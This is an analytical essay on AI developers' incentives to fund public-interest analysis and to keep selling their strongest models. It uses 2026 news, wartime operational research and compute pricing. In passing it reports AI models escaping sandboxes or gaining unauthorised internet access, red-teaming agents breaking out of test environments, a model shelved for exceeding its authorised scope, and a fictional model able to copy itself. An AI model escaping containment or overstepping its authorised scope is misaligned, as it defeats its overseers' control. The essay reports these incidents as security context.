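Investors may also object to paying for analysis that benefits everybody. Anthropic announced in October, before its shares went on sale, that it would give some of them to a public benefit fund. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the announcement helped potential investors "know what they're buying". A reserve of compute would have been easier to announce before the listing too. Anthropic listed on 19 November,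 so a new reserve would now come at the expense of people who bought shares without expecting one. OpenAI was still preparing its listing in October.

Even a developer that cared only about the world might refuse to pay for the analysis. Losing a percentage point of its chance of winning would give that point to its rival, which would matter to the developer only if it believed the world would be worse off if the rival won. If it put that difference at more than 2,000, the expected loss to the world from one point would exceed the 20 that the analysis was worth. Someone who thinks the race will decide whether humanity survives could easily choose a number that large. Calvin's list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces, includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

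### The pauses of 2026

Developers gave up more research time in 2026 than a one percent reserve would have taken. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for testing).

OpenAI paused some of its work for a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and internal use of the company's frontier models. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

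During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed environments, which *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as "high-compute red-teaming". The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

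Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its general abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities had already moved to teams for safety, compliance, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January.

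Eleven days is three times the longest delay that a one percent reserve would cause in a year, and six weeks is eleven times as long. Both companies kept other research going, so their real losses were smaller. But if every 3.7 days of delay lowered a developer's chance of winning by one point, Anthropic would have given up about 11 of its 50 points. So either it thinks a delay hurts its chances far less than the game assumes, or it expects to gain a great deal from better safeguards.

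The second explanation probably accounts for much of it. A company whose agents attack outsiders faces lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, and one whose model gets stolen loses what it spent on training. Companies therefore get much of the benefit of stronger safeguards themselves, but they would get far less of the benefit of advising a government on a treaty. Neither company is reported to have moved chips or staff to that kind of work.

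The pauses also show that fear of investors doesn't always keep a developer from delaying its work. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. Its investors had fair warning, since risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026).

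Both companies now ask for limits that would also apply to their rivals, as the game predicts. Amodei wants to put his safeguards into law because he doubts voluntary measures will be enough. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. However, a company gives up little by asking for a rule, and each will prefer a version that mostly restrains its rivals.

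Direct cooperation has begun on a small scale. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Three companies are few enough to track one another's contributions, so a shared reserve could start with them if they wanted one.

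### Giving shares instead of chips

Anthropic has found a way to give to the public without slowing its research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5 percent of its shares to the new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the first 5 percent would be worth almost $50 billion. At Anthropic's recent level of compute spending, that would pay for a one percent reserve for more than a century. In the game, the gift reduces what the owners receive if they win but doesn't change their chance of winning.

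The fund could buy strategic analysis at ordinary prices, from Anthropic or from anyone else. Anthropic says that work with both public and commercial value, such as safety research, stays inside the company. By that logic, the fund would be well suited to paying for analysis that only the public needs. Anthropic's examples of the fund's uses so far are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. It has not yet explained who will choose the recipients.

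### Developers' own analysts

The Anthropic Institute is the best-documented case of a developer paying for analysis of public questions. Clark leads it, and it had about 30 people at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams that test the limits of models, study how people use AI and track its effects on the economy. The institute is also developing work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will affect the legal system. OpenAI has employed people to work on similar questions, including the economist Zoë Hitzig, who moved to the institute.

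Anthropic's announcement of the institute lists its teams, topics and new staff but gives no figure for compute. If all 30 people used as much inference as the heavy users among OpenAI's researchers, about $7,000 a day, the cost would be roughly $50 million a year, or about an eighth of a one percent reserve. The true figure could be much lower, or it could be higher because testing the limits of new models can take a lot of compute.

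Some of this work clearly also helps the company. The team described in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and uses the findings to improve the company's models and products. It also publishes what it learns and supports outside researchers. Asking nearly 81,000 users what they want from AI is valuable research that also tells a company about its customers. A racing developer is most likely to fund public analysis of this kind.

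Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, and that the share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that week was typical and the 6 percent applies to the whole research budget, safety gets about $1.6 billion a year at the company's recent rate of spending. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The higher figure for AI-led research might mean that safety will get a larger share as automation spreads, or only that safety tasks were easier to hand over to AI.

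Neither The Business Times nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions a share for forecasting or policy analysis. Anthropic has already done the difficult part, classifying the work its chips do, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures from within the company. Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable numbers, although they have no standard method yet. If developers also reported the chips they reserve for public-interest analysis, each could see whether its rivals were still contributing.

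## How wartime governments divided scientists between weapons and analysis

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States never had enough scientists. Laboratories working on radar, explosives and the atomic bomb wanted nearly all of them, and each scientist who left to study how the armed forces fought meant one fewer building weapons. Both governments still assigned some scientists to this analysis. Their record is evidence on whether a competitor under pressure will give up scarce experts for advice, and whether it then follows the advice.

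### Operational research in Britain

Operational research uses scientific methods to study military operations, mostly from combat records, so that commanders can improve them. In Britain it began with radar. In September 1939 a group from the radar research station moved to the headquarters of Fighter Command to help it use the new equipment. The physicist Patrick Blackett built a similar team for the Army's anti-aircraft guns in 1940. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that hunted German submarines (U-boats).

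Radar laboratories had already taken most of the available physicists, so Blackett recruited more widely. HistoryNet quotes a member of his Coastal Command section who counted 17 scientists, only three of them physicists. Eight came from physiology or biology, including a specialist in oyster reproduction. The section never had more than about 25 members, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Six of them were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society.

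The section's best-known finding concerned depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. Aircrews usually set them to explode at 100 to 150 feet. E. J. Williams, a physicist in the section, analysed the air attacks made up to August 1941 and found that only about 1 percent had definitely sunk the U-boat and another 2.5 percent had probably done so. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible when the aircraft struck or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. A 250-pound charge was deadly only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could not sink a boat on the surface. Crews had little chance of hitting a boat that had dived earlier, because it could have gone in any direction. Williams estimated that a boat at or near the surface was about ten times as important a target as one that had dived earlier.

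The scientists recommended a setting of 25 feet. HistoryNet claims that air attacks "instantly" became five times as lethal, but the Air Ministry describes a slower change. No available detonator worked shallower than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet did not appear until July 1942. The section also wanted a stronger explosive, because the chance of catching a U-boat rises with the cube of the lethal radius, and a 20 percent larger radius would raise it by about 75 percent. But the Admiralty controlled the supply and gave torpedoes priority, so the better charges arrived only in April 1942. An earlier paper had made the basic point about surfaced U-boats in December 1939, two and a half years before aircrews had the equipment to act on it fully.

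Attacks on visible U-boats sank 2 or 3 percent of them in 1941 and about 40 percent in 1944. Better explosives, bombsights and training all contributed, and the section claimed only a share of the credit. It also made mistakes. In 1941 it was pessimistic about a new low-level bombsight that later proved the only successful one of its kind.

Blackett moved to the Admiralty at the end of 1941, after telling senior staff in a talk that numerical thinking could help them avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He set out this argument in *Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941). At the Admiralty, his analysts noticed that the number of ships U-boats sank in a convoy did not depend on the convoy's size. If a convoy of 40 ships and one of 80 each lose four, merging two 40-ship convoys halves the losses. Merging also helps the escorts, because doubling a convoy's area lengthens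 its perimeter by only about 41 percent.

Blackett recalled, in a passage that the Naval Submarine League reproduces, that in most of the important cases the analysts had found the vital problems themselves rather than receiving them from the operational staffs. This is a reason to let analysts spend part of any reserve on questions nobody has asked them.

### The competition for analysts

By March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers doing operational research at home and overseas. The section at Bomber Command grew from 36 members at the end of 1942 to 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants by 1944. Almost all the RAF's analysts came from the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which also ran weapons research. In 1943 the ministry's director of scientific research argued that the ministry should appoint and control every scientist working for the Air Ministry. The Air Staff refused,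 because it thought studying operations was a different job from advising on equipment. The two sides put off the question until the end of the war.

Commanders also competed for scientists. Admiral Mountbatten, the supreme commander in South-east Asia, asked for Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, who had worked for him before. The Chiefs of Staff kept them in Britain, where Zuckerman was helping to plan the invasion of France. In February 1944 they sent Mountbatten a scientist with no experience of operational research, who then waited eleven months for an assistant. The RAF's operational research section in the Middle East reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, though its advice would have mattered most before the battle.

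### The American anti-submarine group

The American navy's group began in April 1942 because Captain W. D. Baker, who led the Atlantic Fleet's anti-submarine unit, asked for it. Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the group. Many leading scientists had already joined secret weapons projects, but Morse knew most of the physical scientists who had recently graduated from MIT and Harvard. He recruited half a dozen people in two months, partly by poaching them from other projects, according to HistoryNet. The group soon joined the headquarters staff of the navy's commander, Admiral King.

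The Operations Research Group, as it called itself by 1945, sent one to three analysts to each naval base, according to its summary report (ORG, 1945). At the fleet headquarters responsible for the Brazilian coast, one analyst at a time planned patrols that helped sink several submarines and a number of German ships bringing rubber and tin from Japan. Another analyst, at Casablanca, helped plan a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar. By the group's account, the barrier trapped three submarines and kept many more out of the Mediterranean.

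The navy's main analysis group had roughly 70 scientists by the end of the war. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar, had nearly 4,000 staff at its peak, though many were not scientists. The analysis group was therefore less than 2 percent of the size of one weapons laboratory.

These accounts are probably generous. The Air Ministry's historian relied mainly on reports that the sections wrote about themselves, and ORG was about to move to a peacetime contract when it described its achievements. In The Santiago Boys' *David Edgerton*, the historian says that scientists' more important role was creating new weapons, and that Bernal and others played this down after the war. But his point is about science as a whole, so it doesn't show that 25 people at Coastal Command would have done more good in a laboratory.

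### Choosing what to bomb

Analysts who advised on strategy had a harder task, because nobody could measure the effect of a raid on a whole economy. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the American army's air forces, set up the Committee of Operations Analysts in Washington. From December 1942 it studied which German industries the Allies should destroy to weaken Germany most in the shortest time. Its members included mathematicians, lawyers, physicists and engineers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target*.

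Commanders largely followed the committee's advice. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the committee's report of March 1943 as the main basis for the plan of the combined American and British bomber offensive. That plan, *CBO Trident*, takes six target systems and 76 targets from the industries the analysts had proposed. The systems were submarine yards, aircraft factories, ball bearings, oil, synthetic rubber and military vehicles. General Ira Eaker, whose crews in Britain would fly the raids, had a board of combat commanders and target analysts check the report, and he called it "eminently sound" in *CBO Eaker*.

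Some of the advice turned out badly. Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because so many weapons needed them and a large share of production was in one town, Schweinfurt. On 14 October 1943 the Americans lost 60 of about 290 bombers in a single raid on it. German industry had stocks, could spread production out and could redesign some machines to use fewer bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Over-all Report (European War)* (1945) found that the ball-bearing raids had no measurable effect on essential war production. The War Department had set up the survey in November 1944 to measure the effects of the bombing, with a planned staff of 300 civilians and 350 officers, far more people than the government had assigned to choosing which industries to bomb.

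The Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group of American economists at the US embassy in London, worked in more detail. The CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting* describes how the unit's staff studied targets building by building, measured bridges, and cleaned a pile of German ball bearings to record their markings. In early 1944 the unit wanted bombers to concentrate on oil plants before the invasion of France. Zuckerman, who was advising the invasion's air commander, wanted them to attack railways. General Eisenhower chose the railways in March. The Americans still began heavy raids on oil in May, and by September German production of aviation fuel had fallen by more than 90 percent.

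The oil raids vindicated much of the unit's advice, but they don't prove that Eisenhower was wrong, since the railway attacks also slowed German reinforcements. Both sides had competent analysts, and he had to choose before there was enough evidence to settle their disagreement, so a larger staff on either side might have added to the argument without resolving it.

### The British dispute over area bombing

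British analysts were more successful at measuring bombing than at deciding its purpose. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had a small statistical staff examine photographs from night raids in June and July 1941. Only about a quarter of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had done so, according to the Air Ministry. Churchill took this up with the head of the RAF, who started work on better navigation. In August, Bomber Command's chief asked for his own operational research section. Its job was to help get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost, which left open whether the RAF had chosen the right targets.

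In February 1942 the Air Staff told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, which in practice meant attacking whole cities. About six weeks later, Cherwell gave Churchill a calculation in support of this policy:

1. A bomber would fly about 14 raids before it was lost, dropping around 3 tons each time, or about 40 tons in all.
2. Each ton that landed on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless, so 40 tons would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
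3. Britain would build 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, they would make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
4. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants, so the raids could destroy most of their homes.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the number of bombers and the share of bombs that hit. Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought the estimate was five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high. By Tizard's figure, the raids would make 4 to 8 million people homeless, which is terrible but might not decide a war. Blackett, who needed aircraft to protect convoys, also estimated that a long-range bomber would save at least half a dozen merchant ships over its service life if it escorted convoys. If it bombed Berlin instead, he estimated, it would destroy some houses and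 kill a couple of dozen people.

The government continued the area bombing. Britain had few other ways to attack Germany in 1942, and Cherwell was Churchill's close friend, while Cherwell's critics worked for departments that would gain or lose aircraft. Blackett's argument had some success in the spring of 1943, when the Allies moved more long-range bombers to the Atlantic. But the government could test his prediction about the cities only by carrying out the policy he opposed.

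### The Chicago laboratory

At the University of Chicago, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, analysed what would follow the bomb, a subject closer to the public interest. Their laboratory had built the first nuclear reactor and helped to design the plants that made plutonium. It had about 2,000 staff in mid-1944, when the remaining weapons work was moving to other sites and some of its scientists had time for this analysis.

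Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist who advised the laboratory, proposed a study of the future of nuclear science, and Arthur Compton, its head, agreed. A committee of seven finished the Jeffries report, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, in November 1944. Most of it concerned research and industry, but the closing part warned that the United States could not rely on a lasting lead in nuclear weapons and argued for international control. The report is not known to have changed any policy.

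In June 1945, Compton asked the laboratory for its views on using the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, led another committee of seven, which wrote its report in about a week. The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, before representatives of many countries. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

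Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee, a group of officials and advisers to the president, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning. Compton and three other scientists who advised the committee reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee kept to its recommendation, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. It is unclear whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, read Franck's report.

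A demonstration of the bomb might have failed to persuade Japan to surrender, so the officials' decision against one doesn't prove that they ignored better advice. The Franck report had seven authors, about a third of one percent of the laboratory's peak staff, but more authors would hardly have helped, because the report arrived after the decision-makers had made up their minds. The Jeffries report came early enough to influence policy, but no one with power over policy had asked for it.

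### What made room for analysis

Operational research got staff partly because it needed so few people. Moving a few dozen scientists to a headquarters didn't noticeably weaken the laboratories, especially when many of them were biologists or astronomers. The Americans also recruited business people and lawyers. Two of the first six people in the analysis section of their bomber force in Britain were lawyers.

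Small sections also seem to have worked better. Fighter Command's section took on so much routine statistical work that its staff grew, its share of good scientists fell, and it lost much of its capacity for original research. Coastal Command avoided this by giving routine statistics to a separate office. A government with a large reserve of AI labor could make the same mistake by using it to produce routine reports that nobody needs.

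Commanders could also see results within months. Analysts at Fighter Command studied film from aircraft cameras to work out how pilots missed, and used the film in training. The share of air combats in which the pilot destroyed the enemy aircraft rose from 15 percent in 1942 to 50 percent in 1944. The Air Ministry gives much of the credit to the training staff, but such figures gave officers a reason to keep their analysts. Blackett could not point to similar results when he objected to area bombing, nor could Franck when he warned about an arms race.

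Nearly all the successful groups also had a commander who wanted them. In the RAF, the head of each section could go directly to the commander-in-chief. When Fighter Command briefly moved its section away from headquarters in 1943, the quality of its work soon fell. Germany's armed forces had no equivalent, which the Air Ministry attributes to the gulf between Nazi ideology and scientific reasoning. Bernal thought this contributed to Germany's defeat, though he was praising his own profession. If he was right, pressure to win is not enough to make a competitor support useful analysis, because its leaders must also be willing to listen to it.

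### Where the comparison fails

Scientists were slow to recruit and move, while a developer could assign 1,000 copies of a model to a government within minutes. Copies of one good analyst could have worked in every theatre at once, which would have solved Mountbatten's problem. But the developer could also easily take the copies back. The RAF could not easily replace a scientist who knew a command's records and officers, so it had a reason to leave him there. Bomber Command kept the head of its section throughout the commander's tenure. A developer that wanted its chips for an urgent experiment would have no such reason to leave a government's agents running.

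Blackett could also choose people whom the weapons laboratories wanted less, but AI agents that write forecasts mostly use the same chips as agents that do AI research. The nearest equivalent to the oyster expert would be a specialised inference chip that a developer could not use for experiments, and only a fairly small reserve could run mainly on those.

Analysts would also have less time in a takeoff. The war lasted six years, so Coastal Command could spend more than two of them turning a good idea into a working detonator. If a takeoff lasted only a few months, analysts would have to know the problem and the officials before it began.

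The most important difference from the AI race is that Britain received most of the benefit when its aircrews sank more U-boats, whereas an AI developer would share the benefit of public analysis with its rivals. The success of operational research is therefore weak evidence against the argument that racing developers would underfund public analysis. It is better evidence that they would fund analysis of their own products, security and competitors. Governments also had authorities, such as the Chiefs of Staff, who could move scientists between services, and nobody has that power over the chips of competing developers.

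## Whether outsiders would keep access to the strongest models

No authority can send a developer's AI agents to a ministry the way the Chiefs of Staff sent scientists to commanders, so officials who want AI analysts have to buy their work. This is cheap now because developers sell external access, which lets people outside the company use their models through products or a paid programming interface. During a takeoff, though, the model that gives the best advice would probably also be the best AI researcher, and its developer might want to keep it for internal use.

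### When selling loses money

A chip costs a developer the same whether it serves a customer or does research, so the choice depends on what each use brings in. Let p be what customers pay for an hour of the chip's work, and v what the developer expects an hour of research on it to add to future profits. Selling can also bring a benefit beyond the payment, such as useful data (b), and do harm by helping rivals (h). The developer gains from selling the hour only if:

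p + b − h ≥ v

As AI gets better at research, v rises and the developer drops the customers who pay least. In an invented example, 600 of the developer's chips serve customers, and b and h are zero. Software companies pay $30 an hour for each of 100 chips, other businesses pay $10 for each of 300, and casual users pay $3 for each of 200.

| Value of an hour of research | Chips still serving customers | Remaining customers |
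|---|---|---|
| $2 | 600 | Everyone |
| $5 | 400 | Software companies and other businesses |
| $20 | 100 | Software companies |
| $40 | 0 | Nobody |

If the developer kept serving the other businesses when research was worth $20 an hour per chip, it would give up $10 an hour on each of 300 chips, or about $26 million a year. A government could remain a customer by paying more. If ten analyst agents share a chip, 300 agents need 30 chips, which would cost about $10.5 million a year at $40 an hour per chip.

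Real prices suggest that research is not yet worth that much more than sales. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that Anthropic's profit margin on running its Fable models exceeds 80 percent, which means customers pay at least five times what the compute costs. At that rate, one percent of Anthropic's compute, which costs about $400 million a year, would bring in $2 billion. Anthropic still sells a great deal of compute, so it presumably expects about the same return from research. That return is 0.2 percent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. In the game between two racing developers, losing the same chips reduced a developer's expected winnings by 2 percent, which would be $20 billion for such a company. A developer that believed this would stop selling. The comparison is rough, because the margin is a guess and the last chips sold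 may earn less, but it suggests that Anthropic does not yet value its lead as highly as developers in the game do.

A developer can also withdraw its best model and keep its customers by serving them an older one. It then has to weigh only the extra money from selling the newest model against the harm from sharing it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this harm matters most when a developer has a narrow lead. A company far ahead of its rivals can sell its model at a high markup, but one slightly ahead may do better by using the model to build products its rivals can't match.

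Some advantages also shrink when more people have them. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum post, argues that a model can be worth more in total if its owner keeps it for its own use, and that the owner then doesn't have to share the gains with customers. In financial trading, for example, a better price forecast earns little once every trader has it. But a developer would find it hard to run every business that could use its model, much as owners of shopping centres usually rent out their units instead of running the shops.

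### Kept inside or priced out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, et al., 2025) describes how a company might gradually restrict access to its models. The fictional OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, releases a model called Agent-1 after competitors match its previous public model. In late 2026 it releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. Its next model, Agent-2, triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and its safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and copy itself. OpenBrain cites this danger when it declines to release Agent-2, but it also wants to focus on its own research. Only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies outside the company know what the model can do.

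OpenBrain also keeps the next model internal. It releases a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public in July 2027, according to a retelling in Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. People learn about the full model's successor only when a memo leaks. So customers can always buy a model from OpenBrain, and the models on sale keep improving, but the company's own researchers use better ones.

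OpenBrain can hold back a model partly because no rival is close. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, two rivals trail the leader by only a month. The gap is that small because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A leader with rivals that close would lose customers much sooner by holding back a model.

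Dwarkesh Patel's argument implies that outsiders would keep their access but couldn't afford much of it. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while developers' compute grows only threefold. If both trends continued, revenue per chip would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year. Developers could use more of their chips to serve customers, but they want those chips for training. They could also raise their margins, but those would have to reach about 95% by the end of 2027. Patel therefore expects much of the adjustment to come from higher compute prices.

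He calculates that a chip able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current spot price. The spot price has risen more than 40 percent since February, and Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice the spot price for 110,000 chips. Supply can't easily catch up, because much of its growth comes from shifting factory capacity from other devices to AI. That capacity should start running out by the end of 2027. Without it, by his figures, compute would grow about 1.7 times a year instead of three.

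He wrote the post in two hours and concedes that millions of extra engineers might make each one less valuable. One reader thought the rent could fall to $50,000 a year once AI had taken over coding, which would still be three times the spot price. In *Import AI 467*, Clark accepts the broad argument and expects demand from AI systems to raise the price of computers.

If the price of analysis rose as much as that of compute, an $8 forecast would cost $120. A newspaper's annual bill for five agents at $3,000 a month each would rise from $180,000 to $2.7 million. A large government could still afford its analysts, but most newspapers and university departments could not afford theirs.

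Older abilities would still get cheaper. The cost of a fixed level of quality fell 97 percent in about two years, a 33-fold drop that would more than cancel a 15-fold rise in chip prices. Epoch AI similarly expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models while ordinary users move to smaller ones, which soon match what the best models could do before. Analysts would be priced out of the newest models, which they need most when studying what those models can do.

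Higher compute prices could also encourage developers to keep selling access. If customers will pay $28 an hour for a chip that does an engineer's work, p rises along with v. But that work is worth at least as much inside the developer, where it also speeds up the next model. Outsiders' access therefore depends on whether the value of AI work grows faster in the wider economy or inside the developer.

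### What keeps developers selling

Developers need the revenue from selling access to their strongest models. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent about $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Investors paid the difference because they expected growth. A developer that stopped selling its best model would have to persuade them that its research would eventually bring in more than the sales it gave up.

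Some investors would probably object if a company delayed releasing its strongest models. When the American government delayed new models in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Investors might judge a delay less harshly if the company chose it, especially if its research was visibly speeding up. Anthropic must now answer to public shareholders, and it has promised at least $417 billion for chips and servers.

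Competition also limits how long a developer can delay releasing a model. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. If a model leads the market for only a few months, keeping it internal for two of them gives up much of its commercial value. This pressure weakens if the leading developers all find that using their best models for research is worth more than selling access. Each could then withdraw its best model without losing customers to the others, although some customers would turn to open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run.

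Customers also provide data, because their use shows where a model fails, but that may matter less over time. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 largely on AI-generated data and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. A developer could also earn money from a hidden model by selling software built with it. In an interview reported by Big Technology, Sam Altman rejected the idea of hoarding the best AI, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands", but nothing binds OpenAI to that statement.

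### The restrictions of 2026

In the best-known restriction, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale for security reasons, because it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic invited partners such as Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation to use the model through Project Glasswing. *What if the best AI model isn't for sale?*, a post on a personal blog, calls this the first time in nearly seven years that a leading developer had publicly withheld a frontier model. The post accepts the security reason but adds that restricted access is also good business. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more narrowly in September, selling the model but limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which had little effect on policy analysts.

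The American government caused other delays. By the end of June, a directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios. Mythos 5 soon returned for limited use.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By late October, a public ranking described in ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* included two other versions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. So outsiders seem to have got access to other GPT-6.1 models while OpenAI kept the flagship internal.

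Commercial rivalry led OpenAI to announce plans to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, bought the coding-tool company. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Developers also try to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

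The clearest case of a compute shortage restricting access is Google's limit on Meta's use of its Gemini models. Google imposed the limit because demand exceeded its capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) also reports that the limit delayed some of Meta's projects. Google kept selling the model, though, and there is no sign that it wanted the chips for research.

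No developer is known to have withheld a model in 2026 because it was more valuable for the company's own research. This is only weak evidence that none did, since a company could have that motive and announce only a different one. OpenBrain, for example, cites safety while also wanting its model for research.

### What analysts would lose

Forecasting scores give a rough idea of how far a few months' delay would set analysts back. Metaculus's leading bots gained almost 19 points in about a year and had nearly caught up with professional forecasters by spring 2026. At a steady pace, that is about six points every four months, so an analyst using a four-month-old model would be clearly behind the professionals again. The loss might be smaller, because some of the gain came from better methods that analysts could keep using.

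Among outsiders, national governments would be in the best position to keep access. The American government has already shown that it can keep a model off the market, so it could probably bargain for access to one that a developer reserved for internal use. In *AI 2027*, officials receive a presentation on Agent-2 and are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. But a presentation would not let a treasury economist use the model to study unemployment. Governments without a leading developer in their country would have much less to bargain with.

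Universities and newspapers would have almost no leverage to keep their access, though they do work that governments can't do for themselves. Today a blogger can buy forecasts from two competing systems, compare them and publish his doubts. If only the developer and a few officials could run the strongest model, nobody else could repeat its analysis to check for bias toward the developer. Shulman's hope that AI advice would sway politicians depends on voters trusting it, and they would have less reason to trust advice that no independent researcher could check.

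### How far open-weight models would fill the gap

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back. Open-weight models would therefore protect analysts from losing access they already had, but this protection is less useful the further these models trail the best ones.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the models behind Anthropic's growth. Other measures give different answers:

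| Measure | Open-weight model | Time behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | The best available | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka's comparison, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka's comparison, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It conflicts with a June Axios report that two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi is Chinese, so an official who refused to use a Chinese model for advice and used Amazon's instead would accept almost twice the delay.

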